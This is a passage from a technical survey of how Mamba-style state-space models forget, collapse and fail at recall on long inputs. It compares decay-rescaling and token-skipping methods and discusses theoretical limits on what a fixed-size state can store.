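At α = 0.999, half of the memory is left after about 693 tokens and only 0.03 percent after 8,000. At α = 0.9999, half is left after about 6,900 tokens and 45 percent after 8,000. But after 64,000 tokens, even this slower-decaying head keeps only 0.17 percent. A decay rate that suits the training length can therefore be much too fast for a text eight times as long.

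In Mamba, the step size Δ controls both decay and writing. If a stands for exp(A), the part of the decay rate that training fixes, then the share of token i that survives until token t is

exp(−a × (Δᵢ₊₁ + … + Δₜ))

and the model writes token i with strength Δᵢ. Halving every Δ doubles the life of a memory but also halves the strength of each new one. On a long text, the weights of all the tokens in the state add up to about 1/a, whatever the value of Δ (as long as it is small), so a smaller Δ spreads the same total over more tokens. Halving a instead also doubles the life of a memory, but it leaves the writing strength alone and doubles the total.

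### How far back a Mamba model reaches

Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2024), in *DeciMamba*, measured how far back tokens still influence the output, a range called the effective receptive field. They took the weight of each earlier token j in the output at the last position L, scaled the weights to add up to one, and computed the average distance:

mean distance = Σⱼ wⱼ (L − j)

If a token 100 positions back has a weight of 0.75 and one 900 positions back has 0.25, the mean distance is 300.

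Ben-Kish and colleagues trained 80-million-parameter Mamba models on Wikipedia text with various training lengths. On longer test inputs, the mean distance grew far more slowly than the input, so the models used a rapidly shrinking share of the text. They conclude that the training length determines the receptive field. In one layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba fine-tuned on 2K-token inputs, early tokens clearly influenced the last output at 2K tokens but had practically no influence at 16K.

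A fixed decay rate seems to be only part of the cause. In most layers, the sum of the Δ values grew in proportion to input length, as it should if the average Δ stays the same. In the two layers with the longest reach, the sum grew much faster, so the average Δ must have risen on longer inputs, making the model forget faster than in training. Ben-Kish and colleagues also found that Δ became noisy past about 10,000 tokens. Since each layer computes Δ from the output of the layers below, unfamiliar states in lower layers could be causing the premature forgetting.

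### Skipping unimportant tokens

A token with a very small Δ adds almost nothing to the state, but thousands of such tokens together still cause a lot of decay. Two methods therefore skip them.

In a few layers with a long reach, DeciMamba averages each token's Δ over all channels, keeps the tokens with the highest averages and removes the rest, so the following layers process a shorter sequence. It keeps fewer tokens at deeper layers, and it removes tokens only while the model reads the prompt.

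Ben-Kish and colleagues fine-tuned the 130-million-parameter Mamba on 2K-token passkey examples. DeciMamba extended the length at which the model could find the passkey from 16K to 128K. A harder test asked for the number of the document that matched a query, after training with 11 documents:

| Documents in the input | 10 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 (about 32K tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M, percent correct | 68.3 | 64.7 | 24.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
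| With DeciMamba | 67.7 | 68.7 | 49.7 | 26.3 | 5.3 |

The method caused almost no loss in performance at the training length here and roughly doubled the speed on long prompts, but it only delayed the decline. The tokens it drops never reach later layers, and Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge that it may discard critical information. On the LongBench document tasks, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba did better with it at almost every length, though its scores beyond 8K tokens were still mostly below 11.

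*LongMamba* leaves the sequence intact and skips tokens only in the channels that need a long memory. Its method has three steps:

1. Multiply together each channel's retention factors over the training length. If the result exceeds a threshold θ, the channel counts as global, and otherwise as local.
2. Run five sample texts through the model and record the usual Δ values in each global channel. From these, work out a cut-off for each input length, such that skipping all tokens below it brings the total decay back to what it was at the training length.
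3. When a token's Δ is below the cut-off, leave that channel's state exactly as it was, with no decay and no writing.

Local channels work as before. The method requires no training and adds less than 4 percent to the running time on average, according to the *LongMamba* project page. However, the cut-off depends on the length of the whole input, which is not known in advance when the input is a continuous stream.

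On books, the method kept perplexity below 20 up to 60K tokens, while the unmodified models passed 40 soon after 10K. LongBench-E is a version of LongBench with more even text lengths. On it, the method raised the average score from 8.4 to 17.3 for the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba and from 8.2 to 17.3 for the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2. DeciMamba reached 13.4 for the original Mamba.

The results on individual tasks suggest that the method mainly repairs collapse. On code completion, where nearby lines often help, the original Mamba improved from 16 to 46. On finding the passage that matches a summary, it went from 4.6 to 4.8. The RULER results are better for retrieval, but they come from Zamba2-1.2B, a hybrid with some attention. At 32K, its accuracy at finding a number in essays rose from 0 to 73 percent. Its average was still only 13.8, even excluding the two tasks with texts full of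 decoys, on which it scored about zero with or without the method.

### Rescaling the decay

Another approach keeps every token and slows the decay directly. In *MambaExtend*, Azizi, Kundu and colleagues (2025) first multiplied every Δ in the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba by one constant. At 32K tokens, the best constant reduced perplexity from about 268 to 23.5, still far above the model's normal level of around 4. Because the sum of Δ differed greatly between layers, they then gave each layer its own factor.

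To find these factors, they take 20 texts of the target length and leave the model's weights alone. They change all the factors at once by small random amounts, up in one run and down in another, compare the two prediction errors, and move the factors in the better direction. After many repetitions, this gives the following perplexities on the Pile:

| Model | 2K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 7.06 | 7.38 | 46,592 |
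| With MambaExtend | 7.06 | 4.84 | 5.72 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 4.34 | 14.4 | 6,304 |
| With MambaExtend | 4.31 | 3.62 | 6.93 |
| Mamba-2 780M | 4.78 | 79 | 378 |
| With MambaExtend | 4.59 | 4.25 | 5.00 |

Azizi and colleagues calibrated the factors separately for each length. Short inputs seem to lose nothing in the 2K column, but those results use factors calibrated for 2K, and we can't tell from the table how factors chosen for 64K would work on a short text. A system with inputs of many lengths would need several sets of factors.

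Passkey retrieval needed much finer control. Azizi and colleagues calibrated one factor per channel on 4K-token examples of the task, then tested the models at seven lengths up to 64K tokens and five passkey positions. The 130-million-parameter Mamba found 91 percent of the passkeys with this method, 71 percent after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, and only 23 percent with one factor per layer. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 83 percent to 80. The scores match a grid of 35 combinations of length and position, so that gap amounts to one combination.

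Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, argue that it is better to adjust A. They prove, for a simplified model with constant retention factors, that the size of the state grows without limit as the factors approach 1 and shrinks to zero as they approach 0. Changing Δ affects how quickly this happens, but they regard the spread of decay rates in A as the root cause. They use MambaExtend's calibration method but apply the scaling factors to A instead of Δ.

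On LongBench, the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 averaged 8.8 without changes, 13.6 with a calibrated Δ and 15.0 with a calibrated A. In passkey tests, with only the factors trained on 4K-token examples, adjusting A was nearly always better for Mamba-2. For the original Mamba, Δ worked slightly better in small models and A in larger ones. Lu and colleagues also compared all four methods by their perplexity on books:

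| Model and method | 2K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 1.4B | 9.67 | 17.46 | 444 |
| DeciMamba | 11.45 | 19.83 | 28.5 |
| A times one constant | 44.68 | 63.51 | 114 |
| Calibrated Δ (MambaExtend) | 4.69 | 3.55 | 1,648 |
| Calibrated A | 5.31 | 6.88 | 19.1 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 9.52 | 115.7 | 1,479 |
| LongMamba | 10.12 | 11.61 | 13.6 |
| A times one constant | 11.12 | 12.71 | 13.2 |
| Calibrated Δ (MambaExtend) | 4.34 | 5.00 | 27.5 |
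| Calibrated A | 4.38 | 3.28 | 4.7 |

The calibrated rows are hard to believe at 2K. It is unlikely that 48 factors, one per layer, could halve a model's perplexity at a length where it already worked well, and Azizi and colleagues saw almost no change there. Those rows may come from different text or a different way of scoring, so they are best compared only with each other. On that basis, A is much the safer choice at 64K, while Δ is as good or better up to 8K. The other rows show a small cost to short inputs for DeciMamba and LongMamba, and a severe one for the original Mamba when every layer shares the same constant. (LongMamba's developers hadn't released their tuning code, so its row may not show the method at its best.)

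### Is recency built into the design?

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, argue that no choice of weights can remove the bias toward recent text. State-space models are the family that includes Mamba, and their proof also covers many forms of linear attention. It concerns a single layer whose retention factors all lie strictly between 0 and 1. If A_max is the largest of them, the influence of token s on the output at token t shrinks at least about as fast as

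A_max^(t − s)

Influence therefore falls exponentially with distance, even when the factors depend on the input. In Mamba models of several sizes, the logarithm of the influence fell nearly linearly with distance, both before and after training.

The theorem gives the shape of the decline but hardly constrains its speed. If A_max is close enough to 1, the bound allows most of a token's influence to remain after a million tokens. Whether a model forgets too soon depends on the factors it has learned, which only experiments can show.

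Wang and colleagues compared Mamba-Codestral-7B, a Mamba-2 model meant for inputs of up to 256K tokens, with the Transformer Mistral-7B on a needle test. The Transformer's accuracy hardly depended on the needle's position, while the Mamba model did better when the needle was near the end. They also trained small models to classify images read as sequences of 1,024 pixels, then replaced some pixels with noise. Corrupting the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy by 81 percent and an early RWKV's by 68 percent, while corrupting the first 32 cut accuracy by about 2 percent in both models. The Transformer's accuracy fell by 8 percent with noise at the end and 23 percent with noise at the start.

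More layers can extend a model's reach, because each layer can pass information further along. Wang and colleagues trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers and found that greater depth helped only up to a point, and helped more at a training length of 8K than at 2K. At 2K, models with more than 48 layers did worse than models with 16.

They attribute this to over-smoothing, in which the representations of different tokens become too similar to tell apart. A state is a kind of running average of the text, and averaging removes contrast. Under assumptions that keep the updates stable, they prove that over T tokens

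largest difference between two states ≤ (1 − A_min^(T−1)) × largest difference between two inputs

where A_min is the smallest retention factor. For T = 2,000 and A_min = 0.9999, the states can differ by at most 18 percent as much as the inputs. With A_min = 0.99, the limit is practically 100 percent, so the theorem guarantees noticeable smoothing only in layers that forget very little. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, token representations did become more alike in deeper layers, and faster than in a Transformer of the same size.

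Slow decay therefore encourages smoothing, while fast decay encourages recency. Wang and colleagues propose "polarization", which fixes one retention factor in each channel at 1, so its value never fades, and another at 0, so it holds only the current token. The model learns the rest. On associative recall with 256 key-value pairs, an ordinary two-layer Mamba got 36 percent right and a four-layer one got 34 percent. A four-layer model with both fixed factors got 82 percent. Polarization changes how a model is trained, so it does not repair a finished one. A value that never fades also keeps accumulating content, which Chen and colleagues linked to collapse.

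### Too much forgetting or too little?

Chen and colleagues found over-retention, the opposite of excessive forgetting. The findings differ partly because Chen's group worked mainly with Mamba-2, while Ben-Kish and colleagues and *LongMamba* analyzed the original Mamba.

LongMamba's thresholds suggest how different the two versions are. The best threshold for Mamba-2 was 0.05, so a global channel had to keep at least 5 percent of its first token over 2,000 tokens, which corresponds to losing half of a memory in about 460 tokens. The best threshold for the original Mamba was 10⁻³⁰, which corresponds to losing half in about 20 tokens. These values are only a rough guide, because *LongMamba* chose them by their scores on LongBench-E, and the score for Mamba-2 changed little over a wide range.

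The tests by Lu and colleagues are consistent with this. In an early experiment, they multiplied A by 2 or 3, which according to the formula makes a model forget faster. This kept the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 from collapsing. If the constants in their comparison of methods were also above 1, faster forgetting stabilized Mamba-2 with little harm but ruined the original Mamba's predictions even at 2K.

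But both problems also occur within a single model, so the version doesn't fully explain them. Of the first eight heads in the Mamba-2 layer that Chen and colleagues examined, three kept almost all of the first token and the others kept less. Lu and colleagues found that as the input to the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 grew from 2K to 8K tokens, the size of the largest state rose from 175 to 1,331 and that of the smallest fell from 0.0030 to 0.0007. They also point out that some of MambaExtend's best factors for Δ were above 1, so some layers did better with faster decay and stronger writing.

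Fast decay can explain recall loss but not collapse. If a model's memory faded at a steady rate, its state after 64K tokens would resemble its state after 8K, and it would predict about as well as a model that had read only the recent text. Perplexity climbs into the thousands only when something pushes the state outside the range it had in training, such as heads that keep accumulating content or a rise in Δ like the one Ben-Kish and colleagues observed.

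This also explains how opposite remedies can both work. Chen and colleagues forced Mamba-2 to forget more by multiplying each retention factor by 0.9999 and each new entry by 0.75. LongMamba reduces decay, but it also stops most tokens from writing to the global channels. Both methods limit how much builds up in the state, which keeps it closer to the states that occurred in training. The further training used by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu does the same. Lower perplexity after such a change is therefore not evidence that the model had been forgetting too soon.

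Slower decay also increases interference. With the random keys used in the earlier estimate, doubling how long every memory lasts makes interference about 41 percent larger relative to a newly written value. This may be why Mamba-2 got worse at finding passkeys when Chen and colleagues reduced Δ.

A decisive experiment would change decay and writing separately, head by head, in both versions of Mamba. Slowing decay only in the heads that forget quickly should restore retrieval of distant needles if fast decay is the cause. Speeding up decay only in the heads that retain nearly everything should restore retrieval of recent needles and stop the collapse if accumulation is the cause. Publishing the calibrated factors for each layer would be an easy first step, since they would show which layers need longer or shorter memories.

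### RWKV and delta-rule models

The developers of all four methods tested them on Mamba, Mamba-2 and, in one case, a Mamba hybrid. The methods that rely on Δ don't transfer directly, because most other designs have no single number that governs both decay and writing. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives the main part of the RWKV-4 update as

aₜ = e^(−w) aₜ₋₁ + e^(kₜ) vₜ

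where w sets the decay and kₜ sets the strength of writing. It would be easy to slow the decay here without weakening new memories, but a small kₜ doesn't stop the state from decaying, so skipping a token would require changing both terms. In Gated DeltaNet, the retention factor α and the writing strength β are also separate.

The sliding window that Chen and colleagues used for forced forgetting is easier to adapt. It works for any state that is a weighted sum of past tokens, including the states in RWKV-5 and RWKV-6. In delta-rule models, the decay between two tokens is a product of whole matrices, so the model would also have to track that product. Simpler changes, such as capping long-lived channels in Kimi Delta Attention and shrinking the writing strength in DeltaNet, have helped some of these models.

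The most direct work on adjusting decay in a delta-rule model is *SpectralShift*, by Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They counted how many directions in the state of a Gated DeltaNet model keep at least 37 percent of their content between a planted fact and the question about it. At a distance of about 6,500 tokens, rescaling the weights that compute α raised this number from 1,036 to 1,308, and the average needle score rose from 8.6 to 32.9. The directions that forget quickly remained, and Liu and colleagues argue that the model needs them to clear its state when the subject changes.

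Their method pulls each of these weights toward the average weight, by a factor that depends on the old and new context lengths:

s = √(old length / new length)

For an extension from 8K to 32K, s is 0.5, so each weight moves halfway to the average. Some heads then forget more slowly and others faster. Training continues on longer texts, with the learning rate for these weights also multiplied by s. After 10 billion tokens, the model scored 45.8 on RULER at 32K, compared with 40.6 after the same training without the adjustment. Its average on general tasks was slightly lower, at 53.1 against 54.3. After 20 billion tokens of training at 64K, the RULER advantage shrank to 0.4 points at 32K and was 2 points at 64K. These models apparently also contained attention layers, since Liu and colleagues treat purely linear models as a separate case.

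*Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) builds the adjustment into the architectures of RWKV-7 and Gated DeltaNet by making the decay depend on the token's position in the text. The models therefore have to track how many tokens they have processed.

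## How much can a fixed-size state hold?

Even a model with ideal decay rates has to fit everything it remembers into a state with a fixed number of bits. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values. If two texts leave the model in the same state, it will respond identically to whatever follows, so it can't be right about both texts when a question has a different answer for each.

The number of bits in a model's state limits how much random text it can hold. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each random token contains log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and no encoding can shorten it. The 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 has 12.58 million state values. At 16 bits per value, its state has about 201 million bits, enough for 12.9 million random tokens. No training method can raise that limit, but recall starts to fail at far shorter lengths.

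### Copying a text

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, applied the counting argument to copying. A model reads a random string of L tokens, then a copy marker, and must repeat the whole string. After the marker, its output depends only on its state, so a model with M possible states can produce at most M different outputs. With V possible tokens, there are V^L equally likely strings, and therefore

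share of strings copied wrongly ≥ 1 − M/V^L

A model whose state has fewer than L log₂ V − 1 bits gets more than half of the strings wrong.

The theorem assumes that the number of states is finite, that all strings are equally likely, and that a single wrong token counts as failure. It holds for any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so a larger network with the same state size has the same limit. Ordinary prose is easier to store than random strings because much of it is predictable.

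Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer Transformer that copies very long strings. It looks for the previous occurrence of the last n tokens and outputs the token that came next. This can fail only if some run of n tokens occurs twice, which has a probability below L²/Vⁿ in a random string of length L with a vocabulary of V tokens. For 1,000 random letters and n = 8, that bound is about one in 200,000. The network can be small because the key-value cache holds the text. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the cache uses close to the least memory any model could use for the task, so the Transformer is subject to the same limit and meets it by using more memory.

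Their experiments show a different weakness. They trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. Mamba learned this perfectly, but its accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. Fifty random letters contain only about 235 bits, so Mamba's state can't have run out of space.

### Retrieving one item

A model that reads a text before seeing the question has to be ready for any question, even if most questions concern only a small part of the text. This can take as much memory as storing the whole text. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove this with an argument about two people. The first runs the model on the text and gives the second only the final state. The second can ask the model a question, go back to the same state, and ask another. If the model always answers correctly, the second person can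 recover every item in the text, so the state must have contained them all.

The theorem covers four tasks on a text of n tokens:

- Give the token at a certain position.
- Give the token that follows a certain token.
- Complete a phrase that occurred earlier.
- Decide whether a token occurs more than a certain number of times.

A recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than n must fail at each of these once n is large enough, while a Transformer with a fixed number of parameters can solve all four. Letting the recurrent model reason step by step before it answers doesn't help, because that reasoning can use only the information in the state. The same limit applies to some problems that don't look like retrieval, such as deciding whether a long list of connections forms a tree (a network with exactly one route between any two points).

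The proof assumes that the model reads the text once, before the question, and can't look anything up afterward. Under the theorem, the length from which a recurrent model can retrieve reliably grows at most in proportion to the size of its state. The theorem doesn't give a specific length at which a particular model must fail, and Wen and colleagues stress that it doesn't make retrieval impossible for recurrent models. If the question comes first, the argument no longer applies because the model needs to keep only the answer, but Yarden and colleagues found that Mamba still fails on long phone books in that case.

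*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* presents the limit as a conflict between fixed computation per token, a fixed state size, and recall that grows in proportion to the text. For a model that reads its input once, a fixed state size is enough to rule out such recall, because the counting argument holds no matter how much computation the model does.

### Recall and memory in trained models

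The tests of associative recall grew out of research into differences in perplexity. For *Zoology*, researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo trained 17 models, some with attention and some without, and found that the models without attention had slightly worse perplexity. To find where this difference arose, they identified tokens that complete a pair of words seen earlier in the same text, such as the second "Rice" in a passage that mentions Tim Rice twice. They excluded pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could have memorized those.

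These recall tokens made up only 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the perplexity gap on average. An early RWKV with about 350 million parameters had a perplexity of 3.82 on recall tokens, compared with 1.98 for a Transformer of similar size. On all other tokens, RWKV was slightly better, at 10.51 against 10.62. A Transformer with 70 million parameters was better at recall than a 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model, which uses long filters instead of attention.

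*Zoology* attributed the deficit mainly to these models' use of filters that don't adapt to the input. It introduced a test called multi-query associative recall, on which these models exceeded 90 percent accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length, while attention did so with a width of 64 at every length tested. Mamba does adapt to its input, so the next question was whether that would be enough to remove the deficit.

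Much of the same group followed up with *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2024). They trained six types of model on sequences with up to 64 key-value pairs and tested them with up to 256. They varied each model's memory size, counting the key-value cache as attention's memory. Within each type, more memory almost always meant better recall. At equal memory, recall still differed a lot between types, and Mamba made the best use of a small state among the existing designs. The researchers also prove that any recurrent model with bounded state values needs a number of bits proportional to the input length to solve the task.

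They then built a model, Based, whose memory size is easy to adjust. It applies linear attention to the whole text and ordinary attention to a short window of recent tokens, often 64. The window handles comparisons between neighboring tokens, for which linear attention is too imprecise, while linear attention covers the text beyond the window. Based outperformed Mamba on recall at the same memory size. The table compares three models with about 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens.

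| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recall tokens | 1.74 | 1.87 | 1.96 |
| Perplexity on other tokens | 8.10 | 8.26 | 8.29 |
| Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) | 42.0 | 30.8 | 25.9 |
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 73.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 36.2 | 30.5 | 28.2 |
| Common-sense questions | 47.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Tokens generated per millisecond | 1.0 | 24.3 | 25.7 |

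The common-sense questions are short, so they require little memory, and the three models scored within a point of each other on them. On FDA, the Transformer scored more than five times as high as Mamba. The last row shows how much a large memory reduces speed.

Ten billion tokens is very little training by current standards, so these scores don't indicate what a well-trained Mamba can do. But when *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) repeated the test with gated linear attention, the state size needed for 90 percent accuracy again rose with the number of pairs.

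### How Mamba stores a fact

These studies showed that recall depends on state size but didn't determine how many facts a state of a given size can hold. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) answers this for associative recall by working out how the model performs it. The paper analyzes a simplified one-layer Mamba without gates, nonlinear functions or decay, which leaves linear attention preceded by a short filter. The model's size is described by the embedding dimension D, the number of values that represent a token, and the state dimension N, the number of values in each key and query.

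Suppose the text contains the pair "B 3" and later asks for the value of B. The model proceeds as follows:

1. It converts each token into D numbers.
2. The filter places a copy of the previous token next to the current one, so the position of "3" now also contains "B".
3. The model compresses "B" into N numbers, which serve as the key.
4. It multiplies the key by the D numbers for "3" and adds the resulting table to the state.
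5. When "B" appears again, the model compresses it in the same way and uses it as the query. The query matches the stored key closely and other keys only slightly, so the result is mostly "3" with some noise.
6. The model compares this result with every token in the vocabulary and outputs the best match.

If D and N were both as large as the vocabulary, every token could have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and recall would be perfect. That would make the state far too large, but directions that are only nearly perpendicular need fewer dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, V such directions fit into a number of dimensions proportional to log V, with a constant that depends on how much overlap is acceptable.

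Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that stores each value at a location computed by scrambling its key. In Mamba, the scrambling is a linear projection, and all the facts share the same table instead of having separate slots.

Trained versions of the simplified model worked this way, with queries that responded almost only to stored keys. The raw state looked random, but when Koren and colleagues projected it back onto the vocabulary, they saw a grid with marks at the key-value pairs in the text. A model with only the recurrence and the filter had nearly perfect recall, but it failed completely without the filter.

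### A formula for recall

The noise in step 5 is the interference between keys that also came up in connection with collapse. Each stored fact adds to the score of a wrong answer by the product of two small overlaps, one between keys and one between values. For random directions, these overlaps have variances of 1/N and 1/D, so F facts contribute a total variance of F/(ND). The correct fact adds another 1/D, because its value also overlaps slightly with other tokens. Since the correct answer has a score of about 1, it stands out from the noise by

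1/√(F/(ND) + 1/D) = √(ND/(F + N)) standard deviations

It has to beat every other token in the vocabulary. The largest of V random scores is typically about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above average, which gives

probability of correct recall ≈ Φ(√(ND/(aF + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The constant a is 1 for one question and about 1.25 in the multi-query test, where random tokens between the questions form extra pairs by chance.

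Take a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, D = 64 and a = 1. The second term is then √(2 × 6.93), or 3.72. For 98 percent recall, the difference has to be 2.05, so the first term must be 5.78 and ND/(F + N) must be about 33.4. Solving for N gives

N = 33.4F/(64 − 33.4) ≈ 1.09F

Recalling 16 facts therefore requires an N of about 17, and recalling 64 facts requires about 70. The table shows the formula's results for models of these two sizes as the number of facts changes.

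| Facts in the text | Recall with N = 17 | Recall with N = 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 32 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 64 | 48% | 98% |
| 128 | 16% | 85% |
| 256 | 4% | 49% |

Each fact added to the state makes all the others a little harder to read, so accuracy declines gradually and the state never becomes full the way a disk does.

Vocabulary size matters less than the number of facts. For 16 facts, a vocabulary 32 times as large only requires doubling N, to about 35. In the first example, 98 percent recall also requires D to be at least about 33. Below that, no N is large enough, because the correct value still overlaps with other tokens however well the model separates the keys.

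When there are many more facts than state dimensions, the requirement simplifies to ND growing in proportion to F log V. This assumes that the overlaps are random and partly cancel. To guarantee perfect recall on every possible text, ND would have to grow with the square of F log V.

### How well the formula fits

Koren and colleagues trained simplified and full Mamba models with many combinations of D and N, and the results followed the predicted curve. Fitting the curve to the full models required a value of a about half as large, so they handled roughly twice as many facts. The theory doesn't explain this difference. In deeper simplified models, recall depended on N multiplied by the number of layers. For example, a one-layer model with N = 12 and a four-layer model with N = 3 both had about 38 percent accuracy on the same task.

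The formula fits less well at larger scales. With vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and sequences of 1,000 to 4,000, accuracy fell faster with vocabulary size than the formula predicts. Koren and colleagues also report the best of several training runs for each model size, to find out what the model can do at all, so a typical run may do worse.

They also prove a lower bound that applies to any recurrent model, whatever its update rule. If the state has S values of b bits each, it can hold at most bS bits. Half of the vocabulary serves as values, so F random facts contain F log₂(V/2) bits. By the same argument about repeated questions that Wen and colleagues use, a model that answers correctly with probability 1 − δ must have stored nearly all of this:

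bS ≥ (1 − δ) F log₂(V/2), apart from a small correction

The lower bound and Mamba's requirement both grow with F log V, so no other recurrent design can improve on that rate of growth. But in the example with 16 facts, the lower bound is about 140 bits, while the state of the simplified Mamba has 2 × 64 × 17 = 2,176 values, or almost 35,000 bits at 16 bits each. That is about 250 times the bound, so the theory does not rule out designs that store far more facts in a state of the same size.

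### One fact in a million tokens

Text length doesn't appear in the recall formula. In the simplified model, a token causes interference only if it is part of something that looks like a stored fact. Even the pairs formed by one fact's value and the next fact's key don't interfere, because trained models learn to represent keys and values in perpendicular directions. Without this separation, *a* would be 2 instead of 1.

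A needle test can therefore be easy at any length. A five-digit passkey contains about 17 bits, whether the repetitive filler around it is a thousand tokens long or a million. Storing a million random tokens would take 15.6 million bits. This is why the passkey lengths that Chen and colleagues measured could grow exponentially with state size, while the number of facts in Koren and colleagues' formula grows only in proportion to state size.

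However, the simplified model has no decay. A real Mamba must also keep the passkey from fading over those million tokens and avoid collapse, and the recall formula covers neither.

Ordinary documents fall between these extremes. If a model predicts a text with a perplexity of 10, its predictions can ideally compress the text to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per token, roughly a fifth of what random tokens need. But longer texts usually introduce more new names, numbers and events. Documents of the same length can also differ greatly in how much the state must store. If questions could concern any detail, a contract full of definitions would be harder than a novel with a few characters.

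### From the bounds to real models

A lower bound on state size shows when a model must fail, but meeting it doesn't guarantee success. Storing 16 bits of useful information in every 16-bit value would require an almost perfect code, and a layer that adds up overlapping patterns stores far less. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured a capacity of about one association per 32 state values in trained linear attention. Their test had 4,096 possible answers, so each association contained 12 bits, or about 0.4 bits per state value.

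Those models were trained only on recall, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text, which may rarely require all of its state. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) finds that the state of a pretrained DeltaNet is concentrated in relatively few directions, which leaves much of its nominal capacity unused. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown their formula applies to language modeling. When they gave pretrained Mamba-2 models lists of random keys and five-digit values, accuracy fell as the lists grew. The largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, did best, but the smaller ones did not rank consistently by size.

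A model can fail at recall without having reached the limit of what its state can hold. A list of 1,000 ten-digit phone numbers contains about 33,000 bits, not counting the names, while the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 has a state of about 201 million bits. Yet Wen and colleagues cite tests in which Mamba and Mamba-2 models with about 7 billion parameters did much worse than comparable Transformers on phone books only 1,000 tokens long.

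## Why do models miss information that the state has room for?

If a model is given a name before it reads a phone book, it has little to store to find that person's number, so the size of its state should hardly matter. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) tested this with 8-billion-parameter Mamba and Mamba-2 models in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. Giving the name first helped, but accuracy still fell as the phone book grew, even within the training length of 4,096 tokens, and stayed below a Transformer's.

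In October 2026, Yarden and colleagues traced this failure inside two Mamba-2 models, the 8-billion-parameter one from those tests and Mamba-Codestral-7B. Every layer in both models has a state of more than a million values, so the problem can't be a lack of room for one phone number.

### One word before the right entry

The prompt begins with a person's name and an instruction to memorize that person's number, followed by the phone book and a request for the number. The books had 20 to 200 entries for the 8-billion-parameter model and up to 500 for Codestral, with 500 prompts at each length. Accuracy fell gradually as the books got longer.

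In a second version of the test, Yarden and colleagues put the word "target" in front of the right entry. This added at most two tokens but more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books, and Codestral improved too. Accuracy still declined with length, but much more slowly.

The flag identifies the entry as important when the model reads it. Without the flag, the model has to match each name against one it read hundreds of tokens or more earlier. A passkey's distinctive form may help small Mamba models in the same way.

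To check whether the model had stored the answer, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the target's profession from the state after the model had moved on to later entries. With the flag, the classifiers were more accurate and began to succeed at earlier layers. The flag therefore improves what the model stores, not just how it reads the state at the end.

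### Changing the gates by hand

How strongly Mamba-2 writes a token depends on the step size Δ, which Yarden and colleagues call the selection gate. Without the flag, Δ was not much higher for the digits of the right number than for other digits. With the flag, the difference was larger.

They then tested whether this difference causes the change in accuracy. They ran the model on both versions of a prompt and copied the Δ values for the ten digits of the correct number from the flagged run into the unflagged one. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Copying the values in the other direction lowered accuracy to the unflagged level.

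Multiplying Δ for those ten digits by a constant had an even larger effect. A large enough factor made the model almost perfect, and a factor well below 1 made it fail almost every time. This can't serve as a repair, because the experimenters had to know which entry was the right one, but it is good evidence that the state has room for the right number. A larger Δ weakens the entries already in the state but doesn't directly change how the model writes later ones. The model still wrote every later phone number into the state and could return the right one.

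### Why the gates react too late

Each layer has its own state and uses the output of the layer below to compute Δ, which controls how strongly the layer writes a token to that state. If a digit is first identified as important at layer 15, layer 5 has already written it at the wrong strength.

Yarden and colleagues measured this delay by using classifiers to distinguish the right entry from the others, based on each layer's representation of the entry's last digit. With the flag, the classifiers could do this after one or two layers, but without it, their performance leveled off only after nearly 10. Classifiers that used the gate values lagged further behind, improving gradually over roughly 10 more layers from about where the representations began to distinguish the right entry.

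To find which layers matter for the answer, they copied the flagged gate values into the first layer, then into the first two, and so on. Nearly all the improvement came from the early and middle layers. In the earlier of these layers, the representations already distinguished the right entry perfectly, but the gates didn't reflect it. Copying whole representations instead of just the gate values gave about the same improvement, even though it also corrects where the model writes and how it reads. Writing strength therefore seems to be the main problem in those layers.

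The underlying cause remains unclear. During training, nearby text may be useful for prediction so much more often than distant text that the model never learns to bring distant information to the gates quickly. The design may also contribute, because each gate depends only on the current token's representation, and several layers must first add information from the context to that representation.

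### Reading the prompt twice

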